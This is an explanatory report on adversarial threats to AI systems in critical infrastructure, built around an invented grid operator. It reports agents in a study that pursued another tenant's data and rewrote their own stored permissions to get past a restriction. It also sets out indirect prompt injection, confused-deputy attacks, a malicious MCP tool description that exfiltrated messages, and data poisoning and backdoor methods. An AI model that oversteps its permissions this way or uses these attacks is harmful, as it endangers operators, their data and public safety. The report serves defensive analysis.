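# Adversarial Threats to the Data That AI Systems Use in Critical Infrastructure, and the Case for AI-Specific Risk Management

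## Infrastructure data and the AI systems that use it

Critical infrastructure means the systems and services, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or national security. The organisations that run these services, and the public bodies around them, hold data that an adversary would like to steal or falsify, such as network maps, sensor readings, passwords and personal files. They increasingly process this data with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which forecast demand, flag failing equipment, answer staff questions from internal documents and sometimes act on the answers. Each of these uses gives an attacker new places to read the data or tamper with it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns from data or responds to it, and of defences against them.

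### The data and why it is sensitive

An infrastructure operator runs two kinds of computing systems. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as e-mail, billing, personnel files and document storage. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the temperature sensor on a transformer, the controller that opens a circuit breaker and the screens in the control room. Because OT can move physical equipment, it can injure people. In their joint guidance on AI in OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the government cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, reserve "safety" for physical harm to people or property and use "security" for the protection of information.

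Security in that sense has three standard components: confidentiality (only authorised people and programs can read the data), integrity (nobody has altered it without authority) and availability (those who need it can get it). A stolen substation diagram is a loss of confidentiality, a doctored temperature reading is a loss of integrity, and a control-room display that goes blank is a loss of availability. Office security tends to put confidentiality first, but in a control room a wrong or missing reading is usually worse than a leaked one.

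CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to prioritize engineering configuration data, which includes network diagrams, asset inventories, logic diagrams, schematics and the documented order of operations. This data stays valuable because a substation built decades ago still has much the same layout. For an electricity grid, the most revealing item is the network topology, a record of how lines, transformers and substations connect. Someone who has it can work out which few components would black out the most customers if they failed together. Configuration files add the settings of individual devices, such as the current at which a protective relay trips.

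Telemetry, the stream of measurements from sensors, loses some of its value to a thief as it goes out of date, and a single voltage reading is stale within seconds. But a long run of readings reveals patterns of activity, and CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that if an operator trains an AI model on these readings, the model may retain them in statistical form for much longer. Training a model on telemetry therefore weakens the protection that comes from readings going out of date.

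Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) are short-lived but give immediate access to systems. Maintenance records show which equipment is worn and which is out of service, so a reader can tell on which day a line will have no backup. Citizens' records, from medical files to benefit claims, expose individuals, and the exposure lasts because a patient cannot change a diagnosis the way an administrator changes a password. Half-hourly household electricity readings also expose individuals, since they show when people sleep and when the house is empty.

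AI projects tend to gather all this in one place because models need large and varied data. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that centralising operational data is itself a risk, since an attacker can use it to plan a more precise physical effect. A supplier often holds part of the data, and the agencies tell operators to find out how AI vendors access and use it, especially when access is remote, in the cloud or offshore.

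### Predictive models

The oldest and most common type of AI in infrastructure is the predictive model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes inputs, such as tomorrow's temperature, the day of the week and last week's consumption, and produces an estimate, such as tomorrow's demand at 6 p.m.

Training sets the weights. The engineers collect past cases in which they know both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the untrained model puts demand on some January evening at 1,180 megawatts and the meters recorded 1,240. The error is 60 megawatts, and a training program adjusts the weights so that it shrinks, across many thousands of such cases at once. With n past cases, inputs xᵢ, recorded outcomes yᵢ and weights w, a common measure of the total error is

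L(w) = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))²

where f(xᵢ, w) is the model's estimate for case i. For a neural network, the program lowers L in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, a list that gives for every weight how fast L would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then it moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction. After enough steps the engineers freeze the weights and give the model new inputs. Practitioners call this stage inference.

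The training procedure does not check whether the records are true. If the meters recorded a wrong figure, the model is trained to reproduce it. Engineers hold back some records to test the finished model, but these usually come from the same meters, so consistently false readings can go undetected. Models also drift, meaning they lose accuracy as conditions move away from the training data, and engineers usually respond by retraining them on new records. Each retraining gives anyone who can influence the records another chance to affect the model.

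Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery, where they look for anomalies or estimate when a part will need replacing. Language models are mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network.

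### Assistants, retrieval and agents

A large language model (LLM) is also a predictive model, but its inputs and outputs are text. Its developers first train it on enormous collections of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text that a user or program gives it is called the prompt.

Such a model has not been trained on a particular operator's manuals or fault reports. The operator could train it further on them, but retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is cheaper and more flexible. A RAG system fetches documents related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Beforehand, a program splits the documents into passages, converts each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the embeddings in an index. When somebody asks a question, the program converts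 it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds their text to the prompt, which the model uses to write its answer.

In a simplified example with two numbers per text, the question "why is the transformer hot?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.2), a ticket about a failed cooling fan has (0.9, 0.1), and the staff holiday rota has (0.1, 0.9). Cosine similarity, a common measure of how close two embeddings are, compares the directions in which they point and gives 1 when the directions match. The question scores 0.99 against the ticket and 0.35 against the rota, so the ticket is closer and goes into the prompt. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and are produced by a separate trained model. The search compares only meaning and does not consider whether a passage is accurate or who wrote it unless the designers add a check.

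An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as search, e-mail or databases. The language model itself only produces text. To call a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and the values to give it. Ordinary software then carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the task is done or a limit is reached.

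The step from assistant to agent can be small. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) in the United States, describes five phases, from drafting and summarising to agents that start work before anyone asks. It places the tipping point at the third phase, when the software begins to take narrow actions such as filing a help ticket or routing a document for approval. In some cases, according to NASCIO, the tool itself has not changed and people have only given it more responsibility.

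### How widely government and infrastructure use them

NASCIO's *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025) polled 51 state and territorial chief information officers (CIOs) in the summer of 2025. Eighty-two percent said employees in their organisations used generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images, in their daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

The 82 percent is a share of CIOs, each describing their own IT organisation, and a CIO could truthfully answer yes if only a handful of people were regular users. *Beyond Generation* later restated it incorrectly as a share of employees. The size of the increase is also doubtful. When the 53 percent came out, StateScoop reported that NASCIO itself thought the number "doesn't seem plausible", so part of the increase may be use that CIOs had earlier missed or not admitted.

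Figures from ordinary officials look quite different. Noveck reports in *تبنّي الذكاء الاصطناعي في الدوائر الحكومية الأميركية... عقبات وآفاق* that 51 percent of American public employees who took an introductory course run by the non-profit InnovateUS between June 2024 and May 2026 had never tried generative AI. People who sign up for an introduction are presumably less experienced than their colleagues, and Noveck cautions that the sample does not represent the workforce. Both figures can be right, since most state IT offices have some users but many civil servants elsewhere do not use the technology.

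An AI tool's access to systems and data matters more for data security than the number of people who use it. State technical teams already use generative AI to write code and analyse cybersecurity events, according to the 2025 NASCIO survey, and both tasks involve material that an attacker would want. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* quotes researchers at the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, who found that such tools often have privileged access to systems and data. MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments* describes a survey of 810 public-sector IT staff in the United States and Britain, in which 35 percent said they were loosening security or compliance restrictions to enable AI access. SolarWinds, which paid for the survey, sells monitoring software and has an interest in such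 a result.

AI governance rules are also spreading, at least on paper. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that 78 percent of state CIOs had an AI governance framework in NASCIO's 2026 CIO survey, up from 65 percent in 2025. In the SolarWinds survey, only 19 percent of state and local respondents said their organisation had a formal framework and actively enforced it. The two surveys differ in their questions and respondents, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many frameworks have little effect on daily work.

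Agents were still rare in early 2026. Eight states told NASCIO that they had some in production, and the Texas Department of Transportation was piloting one to help assign and resolve complaints.

None of these surveys reports how many grid or water companies run AI on OT data. CISA and ASD's ACSC say only that infrastructure engineering has used machine learning and statistical techniques for many years, and that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. An operator can therefore acquire an AI system by replacing a piece of equipment.

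### A running example: Eastmarch Transmission

Eastmarch Transmission is an invented company that runs a region's high-voltage lines and substations. The rest of this report uses it as an example to show where each kind of attack would take effect. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks to infrastructure, outlines a similar grid assistant.

Eastmarch has two AI systems. The first is a load-forecasting model. Eastmarch's data team built it and retrains it every month on meter and weather data. The scheduling desk uses the forecast to decide how much generation to arrange for the next day, and control-room engineers consult it during the day. The second is an assistant that a vendor hosts in its cloud. It answers questions by retrieving information from Eastmarch's documents, and it can open work orders in the maintenance system, which makes it an agent. Control-room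 engineers, maintenance planners, field crews and a few contractors use it. A supervisor must approve any work order that takes equipment out of service, but orders for routine inspections go straight to a crew. The vendor logs the questions and answers.

| Data source | Used by | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly readings from substations, factories and a sample of households | Forecasting model | The meters, the firms that maintain them, and anyone who tampers with one |
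| Weather observations and forecasts | Forecasting model | A commercial weather service |
| Equipment manuals | Assistant | Manufacturers and Eastmarch's engineers |
| Incident tickets | Assistant | Staff, field crews, and contractors through a web form |
| Topology notes | Assistant | Eastmarch's network planners |
| Vendor advisories (notices of faults and software updates) | Assistant | Equipment suppliers, by e-mail and through their websites |

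The OT network sends copies of the meter data to the office network, and neither AI system can send a command to a breaker. The AI systems could cause physical harm only through a person who trusted a forecast, an answer or a work order.

### What an adversary can reach

Attacks on AI systems depend heavily on the attacker's access. Write access is the ability to add, change or delete data that the system will use, and someone can have it without breaking in. A contractor who files a ticket at Eastmarch has write access to the assistant's documents, and a factory that tampers with its own meter has a little write access to the forecasting model's data. Data that arrives before training can shape the model's weights and so every later forecast, while data that arrives afterwards affects only the outputs that draw on it.

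Query access means that the adversary can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Researchers call this a black-box setting because the model's internals are hidden. The adversary can learn more when the outputs are more detailed and the operator permits more queries. For example, a model that returns a probability with each answer reveals more than one that returns only yes or no. At Eastmarch, every user of the assistant has query access, as does anyone who steals a user's password.

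Access to a model's weights, called white-box access, is the best way to study the model. Someone with a copy can run it privately as often as they like, leaving no log at Eastmarch, and can compute gradients to find out exactly how a small change in the input would change the output. Eastmarch's data team holds the forecasting model's weights. The vendor holds the assistant's weights, which Eastmarch has never seen, so the company cannot inspect the model its engineers rely on. If the vendor built the assistant on an openly published model, an adversary can download most of it without breaking in anywhere.

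Attackers can also target the data stores around a model. The assistant's index of embeddings, its logs and the monthly training files all hold Eastmarch's data in some form, and a thief who copies them does not need to query the model.

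## How an AI pipeline enlarges the attack surface

A system's attack surface is every point where an adversary can read from it, write to it or otherwise influence it. An AI pipeline is the whole path data takes through an AI system: collection, storage, training, retrieval, model input, output, tool use and logs. Most steps copy the data or derive something from it, and give another group of people access.

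### One topology note, stage by stage

Suppose a network planner at Eastmarch Transmission writes, "Until the end of May, transformer T2 is the only supply to Alder substation, which feeds the regional hospital and the waterworks." Colleagues need this note so that nobody takes T2 out of service, but an attacker could use the note to pick a target.

The planner saves the note in the planning department's document store. Twelve planners and three IT administrators can read and edit it, and 20 control-room engineers can only read it. So before any AI system is involved, 35 people can read the note and 15 of them can change it.

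Now the vendor offers to fine-tune the assistant by training it further on Eastmarch's documents, so that it handles local station names better. Eastmarch exports its documents into a training file. Six of the vendor's engineers can read the note in that file. They can also change it without leaving any trace in the original store, and corrupting a training file is an attack in its own right.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, which then hold a statistical derivative of the note. Nobody can read the note directly from the weights, but the model may reproduce parts of it in its answers. Thapa and colleagues list topology descriptions, configuration fragments and credentials among the material that could leak this way under some conditions. Anyone who can query the fine-tuned model might therefore obtain parts of the note.

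The search index needs a copy of the note even if Eastmarch turns down the fine-tuning. It holds the note's passages and their embeddings, which can also leak information about the text. The assistant searches this index with its own account, so unless the index also records who may open the original, a field technician's question can bring up a planner's note. The assistant's users include 15 maintenance planners, 60 field crew and five contractors who had no access before.

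When somebody asks about Alder, the program puts the note into the prompt with other passages, perhaps a contractor's ticket and a supplier's advisory. The model processes all of this as one sequence of text, so whoever wrote the ticket can influence what the model does with the note, even if they have no right to open it. One way to do this is indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. At Eastmarch, 100 people file tickets, and about 40 people at equipment suppliers write manuals and advisories.

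The prompt then goes to the vendor's servers, where eight administrators at the vendor and its hosting company can read or alter it. CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), warns that a foreign supplier's government may require it to act against the customer's interests.

If the assistant opens an inspection order for T2, it may give the reason as "sole supply to hospital". Ten storekeepers and dispatchers read work orders, under access rules written without topology in mind. The vendor's log also keeps the question and the answer. Twelve support staff can search that log, and it may still hold the text long after the planner has deleted the note.

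| Stage | What it holds | New readers | New people who can alter the note, a copy of it, or the text beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store (before AI) | The original | 35 | 15 |
| Fine-tuning file and weights | Full copy; statistical derivative | 6 | 6 |
| Search index | Passages and embeddings | 80 | 0 |
| Assembled prompt | Full copy among other texts | 0 | 140 |
| Vendor's servers | Copy during processing | 8 | 8 |
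| Work orders | Quotation or summary | 10 | 0 |
| Vendor's logs | Questions and answers | 12 | 0 |
| **Total after AI** | | **151** | **169** |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The number of readers rises from 35 to 151, and the number of writers from 15 to 169. Only 29 of those writers can change the note or a copy of it, while the other 140 can change only the text that the model reads alongside it. Eastmarch could remove 80 readers by filtering search results by the permissions of the person asking, and six by refusing the fine-tuning. Neither step would affect those 140 writers.

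### The confused deputy

The assistant has to answer questions from planners, engineers and field crews. Its service account (the account a program uses to log in to other systems) can therefore open every document store that any of them might need, which is more access than any single employee has.

Security researchers call the resulting problem the confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines it as a case in which a user who lacks some privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. The classic case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file in the directory as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

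A request to an AI agent can be an ordinary sentence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access and looks up the salaries. A contractor at Eastmarch could similarly ask an agent which substations have no backup this week.

The problem can also arise when every user is honest. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's e-mail prompted the call.

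Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, measured how little a conventional permission check helps here. They studied a service that holds data for many customers, which engineers call tenants. In the usual design, the agent names the tenant it wants and the service checks that the agent's credential covers that tenant. If E(p) is the set of tenants that credential p covers, one successful manipulation can reach

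Reachable(p) = the union of the records of every tenant t in E(p)

and not just the records of the tenant the user was working on. In 41 trials the researchers gave agents a plausible pretext for fetching another tenant's data. The agents tried in 26 of them, and the service granted all 26 requests, because the check worked exactly as its designers intended. The researchers then removed the tenant's name from the request format, so that an agent had no way to ask for the wrong one. In 12 of 56 trials agents got round this by rewriting the stored record of their own permissions, which the test setup had left writable. These are small numbers from a preprint whose authors were testing their own design, but the granted requests follow from the logic of the check and would not go away with a larger sample.

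*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three common toolkits for building agents. It found that all three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with the values it contains, is allowed.

### Harmless items that add up

Permission systems control access to each document separately, but a combination of documents can be more sensitive than any one of them. Suppose one Eastmarch ticket records that Alder's other transformer is out of service until 30 May, another records that a job was postponed because the nearest crew is on leave on the last weekend of the month, and a supplier's advisory describes a fault in T2's cooling controller. It may be reasonable to let many people see each document. But an attacker who read all three could work out which transformer to disable and when the repair would take longest.

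Nobody can classify such combinations in advance, because a store of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. An employee could always have combined the information, but would have needed a reason to look and days of reading. A retrieval system is built to find related passages and does so in seconds.

Aggregation also makes the AI system itself worth attacking. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's ASD's ACSC with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, points out that agents bring together users' prompts, the documents in a retrieval store and the secret keys to connected services. An attacker who breaks into Eastmarch's assistant may find the topology notes and the login credentials for the maintenance system in the same place.

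### Data that an operator cannot call back

If the planner deletes the note, an administrator can remove its passages from the index and, with the vendor's help, from the logs. Removing its effect on the model's weights is harder. Each training record changes a very large number of weights, and later records change the same weights again, so no particular group of weights corresponds to the note. The dependable way to remove it is to retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on it. That is affordable for a small forecasting model, but for a large language model it can be expensive and may depend on the vendor's willingness to do it.

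Standard privacy reviews can miss this kind of copy. The established LINDDUN method examines each flow of data in a system for seven types of privacy threat, such as linking or disclosing people's records. *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger et al., 2026) combines LINDDUN with a catalogue of attacks on models and uses language models to apply both. For one flow of biometric data, the language models used LINDDUN to identify the risk of unencrypted transfer, and the catalogue to identify the possibility that someone could reconstruct facial traits from the stored embeddings. Encrypting the transfer would not prevent that reconstruction.

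Eastmarch's forecasting model trains on meter readings, so copies have to leave the OT network. CISA recommends a push arrangement, in which the OT side sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. This makes it much harder for an intruder in the AI system to reach a circuit breaker, but it doesn't protect the copied readings. They now sit on office servers and perhaps in a cloud training service, where someone who stole an analyst's password could copy them without touching the OT network.

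Employees also move data themselves. Thapa and colleagues define shadow AI as the use of AI systems in an organisation's work without approval or documentation, and so without a security review or logging. Their examples include troubleshooting, writing code and analysing incidents with public chatbots. An engineer who pastes the Alder note into one to get a tidier summary copies it to a third party's servers, with no attacker involved. Eastmarch has no record of the copy, no contract covering it and no way to ask for its deletion, so the table above cannot include the people who can read it there. Blocking well-known chatbot sites on office computers would help somewhat, but the engineer could still use one on a phone.

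### Models, libraries and connectors from elsewhere

No operator builds its whole AI system. The AI supply chain includes data sources, labelling services, model weights, software libraries, retrieval documents, cloud providers, hardware and update channels. An adversary who can alter any one of these can reach the operator's systems without attacking the operator directly.

Suppose Eastmarch's data team downloads a pre-trained forecasting model to save months of work. Some common model file formats store program objects as well as numbers, and the software that loads them rebuilds those objects by executing instructions in the file. A malicious file can therefore run code on the team's computer before the model makes any forecasts. Mellafe Zuvic notes that safer formats and scanning partly address this risk. A model can also contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only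 when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoor consists of ordinary-looking weights, so a scan for malicious code doesn't find it, and detecting backdoors remains an open research problem.

Connectors, the programs that link a model to tools, add more suppliers to the pipeline. ASD's ACSC describes "squatting", in which attackers publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. Software developers have seen this for years with code libraries. AI agents add another weakness because the model chooses tools partly by their written descriptions and picks those with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can therefore make the model more likely to choose a malicious tool by describing it persuasively.

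One supplier may also serve many operators. If Eastmarch's vendor runs the same assistant for a dozen grid companies, one tampered update reaches all of them at once, however carefully each guards its own network. Operators can ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and software that went into a product, but Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for producing one immature. The evidence on what would happen after such an update is also thin. Of the 226 sources kept in their review, they assigned only 23 to the spread of AI failures between infrastructure systems, and they acknowledge that such cascades are hard to observe. While it is well established that operators share components, the claim that a compromised one would cause failures across a whole sector is plausible but largely untested.

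### The Model Context Protocol

Each pairing of an AI application with a tool used to need a custom connector, so an organisation with five applications and 20 tools might need 100. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, is a common standard for these connections. With MCP, each application and each tool needs one adapter, so the same organisation would need 25. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, Anthropic lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted MCP.

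An MCP server provides access to one or more tools and lists each tool's name, description and valid request format. An MCP client runs alongside the model. If Eastmarch's assistant used MCP to open a work order, the model would write a request, the client would pass it to the maintenance server, and the server would run the tool and return the result, which would then become part of the prompt. Servers can also send requests to the client, reversing the usual direction.

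In its information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency's main criticism is that the protocol leaves most security decisions to whoever builds the client and the server, and that many builders do not make them.

Identity checks are optional in MCP, and many implementations omit them. Implementations that do check identity often fail to separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. The protocol also provides no way for the client and server to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. If a request came from a contractor who may file inspections but not cancel them, MCP itself would not pass that role or its limits to Eastmarch's maintenance server.

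Approval is also weak because a server can often change what it does after the user first clicks "allow", without new approval. In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious server to a client that was already linked to a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it with a hostile one after its second use. The new description led the client to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages.

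Access often depends on bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for anyone who holds them. MCP does not require that tokens expire or that operators can revoke them, so a stolen token may keep working. NSA adds that servers often fail to keep the data of separate tasks apart. For example, a developer might set up a server that looks up the weather for a location, and a colleague might later extend it to handle records of the assets there, without anyone adding restrictions. NSA also says that many servers keep only minimal logs or none. After a theft, investigators would then be unable to reconstruct which requests took which data.

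The sheet gives no counts, so "many implementations" could mean a third or nearly all. Several of its examples are researchers' demonstrations. The gaps in the protocol are less open to dispute, since the specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. The agency recommends using maintained software, giving each tool the least access it needs, running tools in isolation, signing messages and giving them an expiry time, logging every call with its exact values, and scanning the network for unauthorised servers. It notes that ordinary software practices can achieve most of this.

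### Which of these risks are new

Any added software brings more copies of data, more accounts, another supplier and more bugs. A cloud document-search product without AI would also have put the Alder note on a vendor's servers and in the vendor's logs. NSA lists one flaw that let attackers run code because a program for testing MCP servers accepted unverified input. The program's developers fixed it with an update, as they would a flaw in any other product. ASD's ACSC accordingly calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and wants organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks.

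AI makes some old security problems worse. The confused deputy problem predates language models, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that it can defeat many kinds of process. According to the paper, language models are especially prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Aggregation is also an old problem, and AI makes it easier. Thapa and colleagues treat shadow AI as one of the clearest expansions of the attack surface that frontier AI has brought. This seems to understate the earlier problem, since office workers were pasting confidential letters into free translation websites years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The tools can now do many more tasks, so people have a reason to paste more material into them.

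The model's weights and its prompt have no close counterpart in earlier software. The weights can hold traces of a record that nobody can find and delete, or a backdoor that no code review will reveal. In the prompt, instructions and data arrive as the same kind of text. Conventional remedies for the confused deputy problem assume that a program can reliably tell a command from a document. Baig and colleagues argue that a language model cannot, because its input does not separate the two.

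They add that testing cannot make up for this, because passing any number of trials limits the likely failure rate but does not show that failure is impossible. If 1,000 independent test attacks all fail, the standard 95 percent confidence bound still allows a true success rate of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who can file tickets at Eastmarch would need about 330 attempts on average for one success, and probably fewer, because a real attacker looks for wording that the testers did not try.

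## Poisoned training data

An attacker who can change the data a model trains on does not need to touch the model itself. Data poisoning means placing malicious material in that data. At Eastmarch, the poison could be false meter readings in the forecasting model's monthly training file. It could also be web pages that went into the vendor's language model years before Eastmarch signed the contract. (False documents in the assistant's search index can mislead it too, but they do not change the weights, so they are a separate problem.)

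### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Researchers often describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose P from C to maximise A(w\*), where w\* is the w that minimises L(w; D ∪ P)

D is the honest training data, P is the attacker's poison, and D ∪ P is the combined data the defender trains on. C is the set of poisons the attacker could insert, which depends on how many records they can write and how odd those records can look before somebody notices. L is the training error, w stands for the model's weights, and w\* for the weights at the end of training. A is the attacker's score, such as the forecast error on a chosen day. The defender solves the inner problem by training as usual, and the attacker solves the outer problem by choosing poison that will lead this training to the weights they want.

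For a very simple forecasting model, the attacker can calculate the effect of poisoned data by hand. Suppose the model is a single number, its estimate of demand at 6 p.m., and Eastmarch trains it on readings from n past evenings by minimising the squared error. The estimate is then the average of the n readings. If the attacker adds δ megawatts to m of them, the forecast rises by (m/n) × δ. Adding 50 megawatts to 6 of 60 readings raises it by 5 megawatts. Doubling the number of unaltered readings would roughly halve the effect, because for a given δ, the rise in this model depends only on the share of readings the attacker alters.

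No such formula exists for a large neural network. The attacker would have to train a model with each candidate poison to score it, and usually knows neither D nor the training settings. Most of the language-model experiments below therefore skip the optimisation. The researchers produce poison by a fixed procedure, train a model on it and measure A.

### Degrading a model, targeting one input and planting a backdoor

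An attacker who wants to make a model useless sets A to the model's average error on all inputs. Eastmarch would probably notice such an attack, provided it tests the model on readings the attacker has not also falsified. In a targeted attack, the attacker sets A to the model's error on one input, such as the input for a particular winter evening's forecast, and leaves the other forecasts alone.

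In a backdoor attack, A is the error on any input that contains the trigger, and the attacker also wants every other output to stay normal. The trigger for Eastmarch's forecasting model might be a certain factory meter reporting the same figure four times in a row. The attacker could then cause a bad forecast on any day they chose.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss a backdoor because it averages over many held-out records, few or none of which contain the trigger. Suppose the model's usual error is 25 megawatts and the backdoor causes an error of 200. A 31-day month has 1,488 half-hours. If the trigger occurs in none of them, the average error doesn't change, and if it occurs in one, the average rises to about 25.1 megawatts, which nobody would investigate.

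### How an outsider reaches the data

Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker had already put poisoned data into the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways an outsider could do this.

Split-view poisoning is one way to poison training data. The maintainers of large image collections often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, because storing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images later, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. The maintainer and the user then see different images under the same caption.

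The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, for $60. A second collection, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to compile, and by the day of its release 0.1 percent of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, the team bought six domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

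Working on their own computers, the researchers then simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M, hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The trained model misclassified the target picture in 60 percent of cases. Attacks meant to make a filter label a harmless picture as unsafe worked more than 90 percent of the time.

The other method, frontrunning, targets datasets built from snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves any that is on the page when it is taken. English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and saved articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be saved, mostly to within about 30 minutes. Using these predictions and records of how long past vandalism had stayed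 up, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshots of 6.5 percent of articles.

That estimate assumes that nobody stops the attacker, and the researchers say that limits on editing and bans on offending addresses would probably keep the real figure lower. *AI Data Security*, which NSA published with five partner agencies in May 2025, states that attackers could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia but does not mention this assumption.

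Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers before publishing. Six of the collections now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check these hashes. Three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. The team suggested that Wikipedia shuffle the order of its snapshots or hold each one back until moderators had reviewed recent edits, and Wikipedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. In 2025, the NSA still described the snapshots as taken at known times.

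Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the image collections for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain trick, and found none.

### The 250-document experiment

For a language model trained on trillions of words, 0.01 percent of the training data would be more than 100 million words. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight, so the largest had over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

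The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each began like a normal document, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model output gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

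They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to mean visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

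The team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. In one test they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish on request is only a nuisance, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether it survives post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

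Anthropic also argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, and someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. The attacker must also choose the poison first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards, which is an advantage only if the defender can recognise the poison.

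### What later experiments found

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then post-trained them on only clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program. In the more successful version, the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that would occur naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker would not have to insert anything after training.

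The backdoor survived when the poison was 0.1 percent of the text. Given 32 attempts at each request containing the trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7 percent of the requests. The figures for the two smaller agents were 51.9 and 13.1 percent. General test scores did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent.

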